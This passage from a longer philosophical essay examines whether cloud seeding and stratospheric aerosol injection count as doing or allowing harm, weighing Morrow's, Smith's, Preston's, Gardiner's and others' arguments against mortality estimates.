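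Rainmaker's openness let outsiders check the accusation within days but did not protect the company from it. The episode suggests that a responsibility cost based on public anger has no natural limit. If people will blame a company for a flood 150 miles from the clouds it seeded, it can expect blame for almost any disaster that follows its flights. A company can avoid such blame only by never seeding, and the Betsy episode suggests that even cancelling a planned seeding may not prevent it.

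Some legislators want to stop weather modification altogether. Conklin and Blount (2025) note in *Bad Policy Runs Downhill* that the Tennessee Senate passed a bill in March 2024, more than a year before the Texas floods, to prohibit releasing chemicals into the air to affect the weather. Under such a ban, in effect, no likely benefit could outweigh the responsibility for intervening, whether the seeding is for a farmer's dry field or a dangerous storm.

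Present evidence suggests that seeding hurricanes with silver iodide is useless, so banning it would do almost no harm. A ban on a method that worked would be harder to defend. In the example, it would mean accepting an average of $190 million more damage from each storm, mostly to spare officials from answering for the storms that got worse. A narrower law could require seeders to publish their flights in advance, carry insurance and stop when severe weather is forecast. That would reduce the chance of real harm and make false accusations easier to disprove, while leaving people free to test better methods.

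## Solar geoengineering: a new harm or a redirected one?

Hurricane seeders worked on one storm at a time, whereas solar geoengineering would cool the whole planet by reflecting some sunlight, changing the weather even for people who had never heard of it. In 2014 the philosophers David Morrow and Patrick Taylor Smith disagreed about whether this would create a new threat or redirect an existing one, as the bystander redirects the trolley. The answer affects how much good solar geoengineering would have to do to justify its harms.

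### How injection would cool the planet

The most studied method, stratospheric aerosol injection, copies large volcanic eruptions. A United Nations panel explains the process in *Environmental consequences of interacting effects of changes in stratospheric ozone*. An eruption can throw sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it reacts with water vapour to form a haze of sulphuric acid. The haze reflects sunlight and cools the ground. Aircraft could release sulphur dioxide at a similar height, but the haze would settle out within a year or two, so the flights would have to continue as long as people wanted the cooling.

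*Air quality impacts of stratospheric aerosol injections are likely small* (Wang, Visioni and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated programme that begins in 2035 and releases sulphur dioxide about 21.5 kilometres up at four latitudes, two in each hemisphere. The programme adjusts the amount each year to hold the planet at 1.5°C above its preindustrial temperature while greenhouse gas emissions follow a moderate path. Where the releases happen matters because cooling one hemisphere more than the other can shift the tropical rain belt.

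Injection might deprive some regions of rain they depend on. Sulphate that sinks to ground level pollutes the air. The haze can also damage the ozone layer, letting through more ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancers. And because injection leaves the carbon dioxide in place, the warming it had offset would return within years if the flights suddenly stopped. In one scenario the UN panel considered, governments do little to cut emissions and injections have to keep growing to hold warming at 1.5°C, so a sudden stop would become more dangerous with each decade.

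### Research, companies and bans in 2026

Nobody has yet tried injection on a scale that would change the climate, but interest is growing. In October 2026, more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik for a three-day summit on deliberate climate intervention, according to Heatmap's *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). A few years earlier, hundreds of researchers had signed a call for governments to stop funding such research. Some governments, most notably Britain's, fund it.

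Private companies are also involved. Young's *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) reports that the start-up Stardust hopes to sell to governments. *Uptake of stratospheric species on minerals proposed for stratospheric aerosol injection* (2026), a laboratory study of alternatives to sulphate, has three authors with ties to the company. In *Planetary Power* (2026), Lazard argues that states and companies increasingly seem to pursue these technologies for strategic advantage, while regulation lags.

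Opponents want to stop solar geoengineering before anyone deploys it. Legal Planet's *The Politics of Geoengineering Are Getting Stranger* describes a surge of US state bills to ban it, along with federal pressure on a small start-up that said it was already doing it. It attributes the surge partly to conspiracy theories about aircraft trails, which have brought together populists on the right and left. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) presents a more scholarly case from researchers who conclude that international law weighs against using the technology. A precautionary rule that considered only the risks of acting would have the same effect as a very high harm weight, w.

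### Starting a flood to stop a fire

Morrow (2014), in *Starting a Flood to Stop a Fire?*, responds to a remark he had heard from scientists in the field. People are already changing the climate, they said, so what could be wrong with changing it deliberately to reduce the risks? Holstein (2015), in *Solar Radiation Management Through an Ethical Lens*, a master's thesis about Morrow's paper, quotes his formal version of their reasoning. In simpler words, it runs as follows:

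1. People know that their emissions are making humanity's risks significantly worse.
2. "Responsible" solar geoengineering means a form that people believe, with very high confidence, would leave humanity with lower risks than any climate they could reasonably expect without it.
3. When humanity faces great risk, an action that reduces the risk is permissible, provided that no feasible alternative would reduce it more and no moral constraint forbids the action.
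4. No moral constraint forbids responsible solar geoengineering.
5. Responsible solar geoengineering is therefore permissible whenever it would reduce risks more than feasible emission cuts and adaptation would.

Morrow attacks the fourth step. His main argument against it uses the doctrine of doing and allowing:

1. It is morally worse to bring about a harm, by starting or sustaining the sequence of events that leads to it, than merely to allow it.
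2. Governments that began injection would start a new sequence, endangering some people to reduce the risks that others face.
3. Governments that held back would only allow an existing sequence, the warming, to continue.
4. Injection therefore needs a stronger justification than holding back, even if it would lower the overall risk.

Morrow illustrates this with a wildfire that threatens the edge of a large city. The government can let it burn, or it can open a dam to put it out and destroy a small town in the water's path. Unlike the city, the town is safe unless the government releases the water. Morrow concludes that the damage prevented would have to be very large to justify flooding the town.

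The scientists' argument requires only that injection prevent more harm (S) than it causes (H). Morrow replies that harm caused counts for more than harm prevented, so S must be greater than wH, with w above 1. His argument creates a presumption against injection that a large enough benefit can override. He expected critics of solar geoengineering to find this conclusion surprisingly moderate.

Morrow's third premise is open to doubt because, on his own definition, sustaining a harmful sequence counts as bringing about the harm, and people add to the warming every day. He replies that today's governments did not start fossil fuel use, but Holstein points out that they help sustain it with subsidies. If governments are doing harm either way, they look more like Foot's driver than the bystander. This objection is strongest for the countries that have emitted the most, and weaker for a low-lying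 island state that has emitted very little.

Morrow also applies the doctrine of double effect. He concedes that neither burning fuel nor injecting sulphur dioxide is intended to cause harm, but some side effects seem too close to what a person intends for the doctrine to excuse them. In an example of Foot's, cavers can escape a flooding cave only by dynamiting a hole right beside a companion stuck in the exit. They can hardly call his death a mere side effect. Morrow suggests that deliberately changing the climate is similarly close to the harmful changes that may follow, while generating electricity is not. This is much less convincing than his first argument, because a drought on another continent, which may never happen, is not close to the release of sulphur dioxide in the way that the caver's death is to the explosion.

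### Does reflecting sunlight redirect a threat?

Patrick Taylor Smith's *Redirecting Threats, the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing* (2014) challenges Morrow's second premise. Smith thinks the doctrine fits the bystander awkwardly, because the bystander puts the workman in danger but neither starts nor sustains the threat. Smith would also treat Morrow's wildfire case differently if the government, instead of releasing a flood, used its few firebreaks to steer the flames toward a less damaging place.

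Smith then applies this to the climate. Warming is dangerous because the atmosphere retains too much of the sun's energy. Injection makes the planet more reflective, so less energy stays. He therefore describes it as diverting sunlight from a place where it would do harm, as the switch diverts the trolley. On this view, injection need not meet the high standard that applies to starting a new threat.

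Smith accepts that aerosols have other effects, such as changing how much rain falls and where. He compares these to a case in which the bystander cannot turn the trolley without throwing splinters at someone sitting beside the track. The higher standard would apply to the injury from the splinters, but not to the workman's death. Similarly, it might apply to droughts that the aerosols cause, but not to the direct effects of reflecting sunlight.

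But the diverted trolley spares five people and hits another, while sunlight that bounces off the haze goes into space and hits nobody, which is more like turning the trolley onto an empty track. Any harm must come either from the cooling itself, such as more deaths in cold winters, or from other effects of the haze. Smith's comparison is most persuasive about the cooling, since that is the purpose of the intervention, but no victim suffers the same harm that someone else escaped.

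In *Who May Geoengineer*, Smith (2016) thinks that redirecting a threat onto innocent people carries a heavy burden of its own, so he does not mean to make injection look easy to justify. He compares two cases of self-defence against an assassin. In one, a man shoots at the assassin, and the bullet goes through a wall and hits a bystander. In the other, he changes the number on his door so that the assassin attacks his neighbour instead. Smith finds the second much harder to defend, because the neighbour's death seems in some sense a necessary part of the man's escape. He thinks injection is similar, since the cooling that makes it useful also makes it dangerous.

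The example shows less than Smith suggests. If the neighbour were away, changing the number would still save the man, so by Thomson's test he is not using the neighbour. His act seems wrong because he saves himself by passing the whole danger to someone else, without reducing the number of deaths. As in Kamm's case with five people on each track, even a w slightly above 1 rules this out. The example leaves open whether a government may redirect a threat when doing so would save many more people than it kills. Kamm also draws the opposite lesson from the close link between the benefit and the harm, since on her account such a link may make turning the trolley permissible.

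### Is a drought redirected or created?

A farming region that a warmer climate would not have harmed might suffer a drought after injection begins. Morrow would say that the governments behind the injection created the drought. Smith could call it a new harm or part of the redirection, depending on how the drought came about.

Injection can reduce rain in several ways. Warmer air holds more moisture, so warming increases rainfall overall, and preventing the warming prevents that increase. Wang and colleagues found less rain with injection than without it, partly for this reason and partly because of changes in tropical air circulation. *Direct Radiative Impacts of Stratospheric Aerosols on the Tropical Troposphere* (2025) confirms that the particles can also suppress tropical rain even when the surface does not cool. They do this partly by warming the stratosphere.

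A helpful test is whether the region would also have lost the rain if emission cuts had cooled the planet by the same amount.

| Why the region gets less rain | Would equal cooling from emission cuts do the same? | Most plausible description |
|---|---|---|
| Cooler air brings less moisture than warmer air would have | Yes | The region misses a gain from warming |
| Particles warm the stratosphere and suppress rain below | No | Injection creates a new threat |
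| Injection shifts the rain belt, relieving a drought that warming would have caused elsewhere | No | Injection redirects a drought |

A region's losses can have more than one cause. Suppose it gets 800 millimetres of rain a year now, would get 880 in a warmer world, and gets 700 after injection begins. If emission cuts would have kept rainfall at 800, the farmers have missed a gain of 80 millimetres and lost 100 that they had. Hardly anyone thinks a country wrongs farmers by cutting its emissions, even if that deprives them of the extra 80. The farmers have a much stronger complaint about the 100, and if losing it turns a harvest into a famine, injection has caused the famine.

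So most of the droughts that worry people would not count as redirected. Even a shift in the rain belt redirects a drought only if some other region would otherwise have had one. *State responsibility for environmental harm from climate engineering* (Reichwein, Hubert and colleagues, 2015), by scientists and lawyers, similarly predicts that injection would probably redistribute some existing risks and could create new ones. Smith is right that Morrow's presumption does not apply equally to everything injection does, but it still applies to the harm critics fear most.

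In practice, the farmers would struggle to show which kind of loss they had suffered. Nobody would observe the worlds that the figures of 880 and 800 describe, just as nobody can observe what a seeded hurricane would have done without seeding. A government and its critics could therefore dispute whether any drought was due to natural variation or to the government.

### Emission cuts as a third option

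The bystander can only turn the trolley or leave it alone, but Holstein objects that governments can also cut emissions. If the bystander could shout to the five to get off the track, or the government could send a plane to drop water on Morrow's wildfire, everyone would agree that this was best. She therefore thinks Morrow's analogy is misleading, because it compares injection only with unchecked warming.

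Stephen Gardiner, the philosopher who advised Holstein on her thesis, suggested a reply for Morrow. By definition, responsible solar geoengineering leaves humanity with lower risks than any climate people could reasonably expect otherwise, including one in which governments cut emissions, so emission cuts alone cannot be the better option. Holstein answers that solar geoengineering is unlikely to meet this definition, given how little anyone knows about its dangers. She adds that the least risky option may still be unacceptable, just as pushing someone from a 100-storey building is not permissible merely because the only alternative is to push them from a 200-storey one.

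Her objection is a strange one to make against Morrow, who was arguing that injection is hard to justify. If governments could avoid the harm by cutting emissions, injection would be even harder to justify. The argument he was attacking also accounts for this, because its third step allows an action only when no feasible alternative would reduce the risk more. The objection is more damaging to anyone who uses the trolley problem to defend injection, because the bystander's excuse for killing one person is that he had no other way to save the five.

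Its force depends on what emission cuts can still achieve. Holstein wrote in 2015 that a great reduction in emissions through new policies was more plausible than injection. Heatmap reports that by late 2026 the United Nations had acknowledged that limiting warming to 1.5°C was out of reach. The University of Amsterdam notes that the November 2026 climate conference in Antalya closed without agreeing on its main decision, and that the draft did not mention fossil fuels. Even rapid cuts would mainly prevent further warming and do little for people already suffering from the heat.

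Governments can also combine injection with emission cuts, and Holstein assumes that any sensible programme would. The relevant choice is then between two options, cuts alone or cuts with some injection, so Morrow's question applies again. However, a government that refuses to cut its emissions cannot cite the resulting warming as proof that it has no alternative to injection, just as a bystander who decides not to shout cannot then claim that he had to turn the trolley.

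### Deaths prevented and deaths caused

Holstein also objects that the workman on the side track is certain to die, whereas injection only puts people at risk of harm. This is true of each person, but a tiny added risk for billions of people can make some deaths almost certain, even if nobody can ever identify the victims. Researchers have begun to estimate the number of deaths.

Harding, Vecchi and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of solar geoengineering on temperature-attributable mortality*, simulated a world warmed 2.5°C by doubled carbon dioxide. They then dimmed the simulated sun by 1.7 per cent, which removed 2.2°C of the warming. Using data from 40 countries on how death rates change with temperature, they estimated the effect on deaths in 24,378 regions in 2080. For each degree of cooling, about 4 fewer people per 100,000 would die each year, or more than 400,000 fewer in a world of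 11.7 billion people.

For the harms, they used an earlier estimate that air pollution and ultraviolet light would kill an extra 26,000 people a year for 1°C of cooling in 2040. With a population of 9 billion, this is about 0.3 per 100,000. Dividing 4 by 0.3 gives a ratio of about 13. (Dividing the two totals would give about 15, but the populations differ.) On these figures, injection is justified only for someone whose w is below 13. It would therefore be justified even at a w of 5, which seems to be enough to rule out the transplant.

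But the benefit of 4 per 100,000 is a net figure, because cooling protects some people from heat and exposes others to cold. In the simulation, each degree of cooling lowered the annual death rate in Delhi by 4 per 100,000 and raised it in Boston by 14. Rates fell for 65 per cent of the world's people and rose for the rest. Subtracting the added deaths in Boston from the lives saved in Delhi gives them equal weight, which already sets w to 1.

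Anyone who thinks doing harm counts for more must separate the two. The next table does this, using invented figures for the deaths added in colder regions. Rates are per 100,000 people worldwide, so a rate of 1 means about 117,000 deaths a year in 2080.

| Deaths added in colder regions | All deaths prevented (S) | All deaths caused (H) | Injection is justified if w is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted separately | 4 | 0.3 | 13 |
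| 1 | 5 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 8 | 4.3 | 1.9 |

The net benefit is the same in every row, but the limit on w falls quickly. The third row is not extreme, since it would mean an average increase of about 6 per 100,000 among the people whose risk rises, less than half the increase in Boston. In that row, someone with a w of 3 would have to oppose injection, although it would prevent 3.7 more deaths per 100,000 than it caused.

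The result can depend on whether Morrow or Smith is right. Suppose, as in the third row, that injection prevents 6 deaths per 100,000 and causes 2 through cold and 0.3 through pollution and ultraviolet light. Suppose also that new harms have a w of 5. If the deaths from cold count as new harms, the weighted total of deaths caused is 5 × 2.3 = 11.5, which is more than 6, so injection fails. If they count as part of a redirection, with a w of 1.2, the total is 1.2 × 2 + 5 × 0.3 = 3.9, which is well below 6, so injection passes.

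The lower weight for cold deaths seems more reasonable. Emission cuts that cooled the planet would also bring back colder winters, and few people think this makes them hard to justify. Harding and colleagues found that, for the same cooling, emission cuts would prevent slightly fewer deaths from heat and cold than dimming the sun would. Boston's residents would mostly return to a risk they faced before the planet warmed. Still, a family who lost someone in a cold winter could say that he would have lived if the government had not dimmed the sun, a complaint they could not make if the cooling came from somebody else's emission cuts.

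### How reliable are the estimates?

The ratio of 13 is very uncertain. The 90 per cent confidence interval for the 400,000 lives runs from 1.2 million additional deaths to 2.7 million fewer. Harding and colleagues estimate a 61 per cent probability that the benefits would exceed the harms they counted. Ignoring pollution and ultraviolet light would raise it only to 65 per cent. Keith and Harding, two members of the team, explain that most of the doubt concerns whether warming increases the average death rate, since it also prevents deaths from cold. There is much less doubt for hot regions alone.

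A probability of 61 per cent is well below the "very high confidence" that Morrow's definition of responsible solar geoengineering requires. These estimates therefore support Holstein's complaint that nobody yet has what the definition describes. Injection saves lives on average, so the estimates do not show that it is a bad bet, but a favourable average is not enough to support the scientists' argument that Morrow criticised.

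Different assumptions also change the ratio a lot. The estimate of 4 assumes that people will be richer in 2080 and will have adapted to their climate. Without those changes, cooling would prevent 21 deaths per 100,000 for each degree, and the ratio would be about 70. But a second climate model, which simulated actual injections, gave a net increase of 2 deaths per 100,000 for each degree in the 2040s. Injection would then fail even with a w of 1. By the end of the century, the same model gave a net reduction of 8. A programme could therefore increase deaths in its early decades and reduce them later, when the world would be hotter without it.

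The estimate of harm has changed too. Wang and colleagues criticise the earlier work for leaving out some interactions between aerosols, air chemistry and climate. In their simulations for the 2060s, injection caused about 14,000 more deaths a year from fine particles and prevented about 14,000 from ground-level ozone, a pollutant. Most of the increase came from changes in dust and other particles as the weather changed, and very little came from the injected sulphate. A consequentialist can let the two figures cancel out, but someone with a w of 3 must count the 14,000 deaths caused as heavily as 42,000 deaths prevented.

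The same study shows how much the baseline matters. Because its scenario assumes cleaner air, annual deaths from fine particles fell between the 2030s and the 2060s both with injection (by about 151,000) and without it (by 165,000). Injection therefore caused about 14,000 more deaths a year, but a government could truthfully announce that fewer people were dying from polluted air than before injection began.

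### What the estimates leave out

Harding and colleagues compared only three effects: deaths from heat and cold, deaths from air pollution, and skin cancers from ozone loss. They did not count deaths from drought, failed harvests, floods or conflict over who controls the programme, nor some possible benefits, such as slower sea-level rise. Their main simulation dimmed the sun evenly, so it could not show how the haze itself might suppress rain. They also caution that a favourable ratio would not by itself justify going ahead.

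The missing harms could reverse the result of the worked example. With the lower weight for deaths from cold, injection passed by 6 to 3.9, a margin of 2.1. If drought is a new harm with a w of 5, only 0.42 additional deaths per 100,000 would use up that margin. This is about 49,000 deaths a year in 2080, roughly a tenth of the net lives that cooling by 1°C would save. One serious drought in a densely populated region might kill that many people.

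The estimates also assume that the flights continue. If a war or a change of government ended them, the warming they had masked would return quickly, and it is unclear whether the people who stopped the flights would be doing harm or allowing it. On McMahan's account of removed barriers, a government that ended its own flights would seem to be allowing the heat to return, like a rescuer who stops holding a rope. But by then people would have planted crops and built cities relying on the cooler climate, as the owners below the Houston dams relied on the Corps. Part of the responsibility for a sudden stop would therefore lie with whoever began the programme without making sure others could continue it or wind it down slowly.

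## Solar geoengineering by those who caused the warming

Few countries could cool the planet on their own. According to Horton (2025), in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, a programme to lower global temperatures by 1°C by mid-century would need a hundred or more specialised aircraft, and only ten states could manage that. SRM360's *Unilateral Deployment* names ten countries with a suitable aerospace industry: the United States, France, Germany, Britain, Japan, Canada, Russia, China, India and Brazil. Arguably only the United States and China could go ahead against strong opposition. The ten countries include most of the largest historical emitters of greenhouse gas, although India's emissions per person are low.

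As Holstein's reply to Morrow implies, a large emitter looks more like Foot's driver than Thomson's bystander. If a government will do harm whether or not it injects aerosols, the harm weight, w, applies to both sides of the comparison and cancels out. Injection would then only have to prevent more harm than it caused, and Morrow's presumption against it would disappear.

The trolley driver's brakes have failed, but a government can still close its coal plants. If future emissions are the problem, it should stop emitting before it considers endangering anyone else. The driver is also a poor model for past emissions, because that carbon dioxide is already in the air and emission cuts will not remove it. The government is more like someone who set a trolley rolling an hour ago and now happens to be standing by the switch. Its past emissions were harmful acts, but if it does not intervene now,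 it will be allowing the harm to happen.

### The poisoner who could still give a warning

Thomson noted in 1985 that some killings include letting someone die, because the act takes time to kill and the agent could step in before it does. In her example, a surgeon has poisoned his five patients, and he still may not cut up a healthy man to save them. Thomson considered a principle that covers only choices between things a person would do here and now. It permits the driver to turn the trolley but doesn't permit the surgeon to cut up the healthy man, because he poisoned his patients in the past. She asked why the present tense should matter so much, and returned to the question only briefly.

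Ingmar Persson and Jason Hanna have since turned this into a challenge to the doctrine of doing and allowing. In Hanna's example, a woman puts poison in a teapot in the morning, and her victim will drink from it in the afternoon unless she warns him. Unruh, in *Letting Climate Change*, uses two variations to show why failing to warn him, or "letting oneself do harm", is hard to classify:

- The poisoner can either warn her victim or save two strangers from drowning. It seems that she should warn her victim, as if keeping quiet would be killing him.
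- Two people will drink the tea, and she can reach them in time only by driving over a stranger trapped on the road. It seems that she may not do this, as if keeping quiet would only be allowing two deaths.

One solution is to treat the poisoning and the silence as one long act of harming. This explains why she should put her victim before the strangers, but not why she must not kill one person to avoid having killed two. Defenders of this solution could add that people have more control over what they do now than over what they did earlier, so a new harmful act matters more. Unruh credits Thomson and Woollard with arguments of this kind, but replies that these arguments can't explain why one of two threats that a person has already started might matter more than the other.

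Unruh prefers to classify the poisoner's silence as an unusual case of allowing harm. The poisoner wronged her victim by putting him in danger, and people owe more help to those they have wronged than to strangers. This duty is strong enough that she should save him rather than two drowning people, but it does not permit her to kill anyone to save him. Unruh thinks the duty holds even for someone who poisoned the tea innocently, because the sugar jar was mislabelled, once she learns what she has done. If so, a country could not escape the duty by pointing out that nobody understood the danger when it built its first coal plants.

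The formula S > wH can be extended to include this duty. Let v be the weight of a harm that the agent set in motion earlier and now allows, where any other allowed harm has a weight of 1. If all the harm prevented is of this kind, an intervention passes if

vS > wH.

The poisoner should save one of her own victims rather than two strangers, so v is at least 2. She may not kill a stranger to save two of her victims, so w is at least twice v. A v of 2 and a w of 5 fit both verdicts. If Thomson's surgeon may not kill the young man, w must be at least 10, but the surgeon would be using him as a means, which may deserve a higher weight.

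The next table applies these weights to the earlier example in which injection prevents 6 deaths per 100,000 people and causes 2.3. It treats all 2.3 deaths as new harms with a w of 5.

| How deaths from one's own past emissions count | v | Weighted deaths prevented | Weighted deaths caused | Does injection pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like any other allowed harm | 1 | 6 | 11.5 | No |
| More than allowed harm, less than harm done | 2 | 12 | 11.5 | Narrowly |
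| Like harm done now | 5 | 30 | 11.5 | Easily |

Having caused the warming can therefore make injection easier to justify. But the table's figures hold only if the countries behind the injection caused all of the warming. If they caused a quarter, only a quarter of the deaths prevented would have the higher weight. With a v of 2, the weighted total would be 7.5, and injection would fail. For injection to pass, they would need to have caused more than nine-tenths of the warming.

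A v of 2 may also be too high for decisions on this scale. It may be acceptable for the poisoner to save her victim instead of two strangers, but few people would want a country to rescue 1,000 victims of its own emissions and leave 2,000 victims of another country's emissions to die. Persson suspects that there is something self-indulgent in caring more about one's own wrongs than about everyone else's. Unruh answers that the duty comes from what the victims are owed, not from a wish to be free of guilt. This seems right but incomplete, because a family in a heatwave needs help just as badly whichever country produced the emissions.

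Instead of injecting aerosols, a country could fulfil its duty to its victims by paying for sea walls, cooling or resettlement, none of which would reduce other people's rainfall.

All of this depends on the agent who caused the warming still existing. Most people who ran power stations in 1950 are dead, but Unruh argues that governments, companies and perhaps even groups such as "developed nations" persist in the relevant sense. On this view, a government that pays for coal plants today and ignores the resulting warming in fifty years would be letting itself do harm. This is plausible for states, which also inherit their predecessors' debts and treaties. It is harder to see how a loose group of nations could owe anything that its members do not owe separately.

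Another of Hanna's cases bears on what should happen once injection has begun. An agent has endangered five people and then pressed a button that will save them but kill one. She can now press a second button that would undo the first. Hanna thinks the agent must press it, because it would be odd if she were forbidden to start something but permitted to let it continue. Unruh suggests that the agent may have to leave the second button alone, because the five are now safe and pressing it would endanger them again. A government whose flights protected millions from heat but caused a drought would face a similar choice. Unruh's suggestion seems stronger there, since people would have come to rely on the cooling and, if the flights stopped, the heat would return faster than it first arrived. Unlike Hanna's agent, the government could wind the programme down slowly.

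### Is a geoengineer more to blame than a polluter?

Injection would change the climate on purpose, while nobody planned to warm the planet. In 2017 the philosopher Christopher Preston questioned whether this difference would make governments deserve more blame for the harms of injection. He compared the blame an agent deserves for the unintended harms of emitting carbon dioxide while knowing its effects with the blame the same agent would deserve for the unintended harms of injection. He assumed that the agent means well and has overwhelming evidence that injection would do more good than harm.

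Governments that injected aerosols would intend to cool the planet, not to cause droughts, just as motorists do not intend to raise sea levels. The doctrine of double effect can therefore reduce the blame in both cases, as long as four conditions hold. Preston relied on a moderate version, in which side effects are less blameworthy than intended harms but still blameworthy.

| Condition | Emissions that relieve poverty | Well-meant injection |
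|---|---|---|
| The end is good | People become better off | People suffer less from warming |
| The means are acceptable | Burning fuel is not wrong in itself | Disputed, because some people think managing the climate is wrong in itself |
| The harm is not intended | Nobody wants the warming | Nobody wants the droughts |
| The good is in proportion to the harm | Plausible for the very poor, but not for luxuries | True by assumption |

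Preston also argued that the geoengineer may even be less to blame than the polluter. It is fairly clear what emissions do and who suffers from them, but much less clear who would lose rain because of injection. Engineers might also learn to steer the harms away from the people least able to bear them. A government that turned to injection because nothing else could prevent a disaster would be acting under something like duress. Preventing the suffering from such a disaster is also more urgent than most of the purposes for which rich countries burn fuel.

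The argument from uncertainty is weaker than it looks. Someone who drops a brick from the top of a crowded stadium doesn't know whom it will hit, but this hardly excuses him. Real doubt about whether anyone would be hurt might be an excuse, but Preston assumes that the government has overwhelming evidence that the benefits exceed the harms. A government with that evidence would have little such doubt, because it must have a good idea of how large the harms could be.

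Choosing where the harms of solar geoengineering fall could spare the poorest people, which would be a real improvement. But engineers who could choose where the rain failed would also know who depended on it. Those people could then complain that the government had picked them, as the people below the dynamited levee at Caernarvon could in 1927.

Duress is mainly an excuse for people whom someone else has put in a desperate position. A bank clerk who opens the safe at gunpoint can plead duress, but a man who robs the safe because he gambled away his rent cannot. To make the comparison fair, Preston supposed that the polluter and the geoengineer are the same agent, but this agent has the weakest claim to duress. An island state that had emitted almost nothing could plead it much more convincingly, though it would bear little blame for emissions to compare with its blame for geoengineering.

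Preston acknowledged that his assumptions about the evidence and the agent's motives might never hold. The estimated 61 per cent chance that injection's benefits would exceed its counted harms is not overwhelming evidence. He also accepted that double effect might also require that no less harmful means would achieve the same end. Injection would fail that condition if governments could still do enough by cutting emissions.

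Preston's comparison makes it harder for someone who flies for pleasure, knowing what the fuel does, to condemn injection merely because it would have unintended victims. Preston did not infer that injection is permissible, and being less blameworthy than luxury emissions is a low standard. A single agent can also accumulate both kinds of blame. A government that had warmed the planet and then caused a drought by cooling it would have to answer to the affected farmers for both the drought and any earlier heat damage.

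### Can the lesser evil still be wrong?

Many supporters of research concede that injection is a bad option and defend it only as the lesser evil. Gardiner (2010), in *Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?*, examines a version of this argument that he finds in the work of Paul Crutzen, the atmospheric chemist whose 2006 article revived interest in injection. According to this argument, cutting emissions is by far the best policy, but governments have made little progress, so people later this century may have to choose between a climate catastrophe and injection. They should choose injection because it would be less bad, but they will be able to do so only if scientists start serious research now.

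Gardiner objects that the people who fail to cut emissions and the people who will face this choice are mostly different. Someone who puts others in a terrible position through her own fault cannot make up for it by offering them an unpleasant way out. She must help them find a better one and compensate them for what it costs. Today's emitters might owe later generations a large compensation fund or a programme for climate refugees, or might have to try risky geoengineering on themselves. They would owe still more if they had let the crisis develop partly because they knew others could resort to injection.

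Gardiner shows how such an argument can evade responsibility with the example of a family who fear that climate change will bring social collapse. They reason that fighting for survival would be better than starving, so they should take their children out of school and train them for combat. Even if they are right that fighting would be better, it seems irresponsible to devote themselves to preparing for it while people could still prevent the collapse. The comparison is a little unfair to Crutzen, because a government can fund research and cut emissions at the same time. It is much fairer to a government that funds research instead of cutting emissions.

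Gardiner also considers whether people can be right to choose the lesser evil and still bear a moral stain. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, the Nazis make a mother choose which of her two children to save, or lose both. She saves her son and gives up her daughter, and years later she kills herself. Many readers think she did the right thing and was wrong to blame herself. Others think her choice was defensible but still marred her life. Gardiner calls such a choice a "marring evil". If injection were a marring evil, the people who chose it would have to live with having killed innocents, and those who left them no better option would have done them a further wrong. Gardiner raises this only as a possibility.

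Svoboda (2015), in *Geoengineering, Agent-Regret, and the Lesser of Two Evils Argument*, agrees that nobody should inject aerosols with an easy conscience. He imagines a "Satisfied Geoengineer", who reasons that injection was the best option available and is therefore not troubling. Svoboda rejects one explanation of what is wrong with this attitude, namely that a climate emergency is a genuine moral dilemma, in which every option is wrong. He thinks people must be able to do what they ought to do, and in a genuine dilemma nobody could. He also objects that morality would then give no guidance when people most needed it.

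Perhaps people can create such dilemmas through their own fault. A man who has promised to watch a film with one friend and go for a walk with another at the same time must break a promise, and that is his own fault. But Svoboda doubts that a climate emergency would be like this, because the people who had to respond might not have caused it. They might belong to a later generation, live in a small island state, or form a group in which only some members were at fault. This is a good defence of the island state, but it is less convincing for the United States or China if, as Unruh argues, states can remain responsible for what they did decades earlier.

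A dilemma need not leave people without guidance either. If the man had promised one friend a lift to hospital, he should keep that promise and miss the film, even if breaking either promise is wrong. Governments could likewise rank their options by how seriously each one wrongs people. Svoboda's case against dilemmas is therefore incomplete, but he can explain the Satisfied Geoengineer's fault without appealing to dilemmas.

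Svoboda uses Bernard Williams's idea of agent-regret, the regret people feel about something they themselves did, whether or not they were to blame. In Williams's example, a careful driver kills a child who has run into the road. The driver is not at fault, but something would be wrong with a driver who felt only what an onlooker would feel. Svoboda thinks that people who inject aerosols should similarly regret the harm they do and the failures that made injection necessary. They can feel this regret while correctly believing that they chose the best option.

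Agent-regret suits an island state better than a large emitter. Williams's driver was careful, whereas a driver who was speeding should feel guilty and owes the family more than regret. A country that ignored decades of warnings resembles the speeding driver, and its regret would mean little to a ruined farmer who received no compensation. Svoboda's later book, *The Ethics of Climate Engineering* (2017), does include compensation in its account of what justice requires when some countries refuse to do their share. He would accept a climate policy only if it is politically feasible, likely to work and morally permissible. Whether it is permissible depends partly on how it compares with the other feasible options. These requirements can conflict. A few powerful countries could start injection more easily if they left everyone else out of the decision, but that would be unfair to the people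 they excluded.

### If there really is no better choice

In *Picking Our Poison*, Freiman (2022) argues that if people are forced to choose between a catastrophe and a less harmful form of geoengineering, they ought to choose geoengineering. Gardiner had suggested, again following Williams, that a decent person may refuse even to consider some options. Freiman replies that people need to know the risks of not geoengineering before they can rule it out. He also points out that those who carry out geoengineering need not share the blame for the emergency. They may have campaigned for emission cuts and prepared injection as a backup in case they failed to persuade enough people.

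Freiman's claim is hard to deny if "less harmful" takes into account the difference between doing and allowing harm. If it means only that fewer people die, Thomson's surgeon is a counterexample, since he must let his five victims die rather than kill one person to save them. The claim is safest when the death tolls are very far apart. Injection is far easier to justify if it would prevent a hundred times as many deaths as it would cause than if it would prevent two or three times as many.

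Freiman also mentions Eric Mack's view that a hiker may break into an empty cabin to avoid freezing to death if he compensates the owner. By the same reasoning, governments might use injection to avert a catastrophe if those who benefited compensated those who were harmed. Money can replace a cabin door or a lost harvest, but it does much less for a family that has lost someone to famine. A hiker who is freezing because he carelessly burned his own tent may still break in, but he has no right to ask the owner to share the cost.

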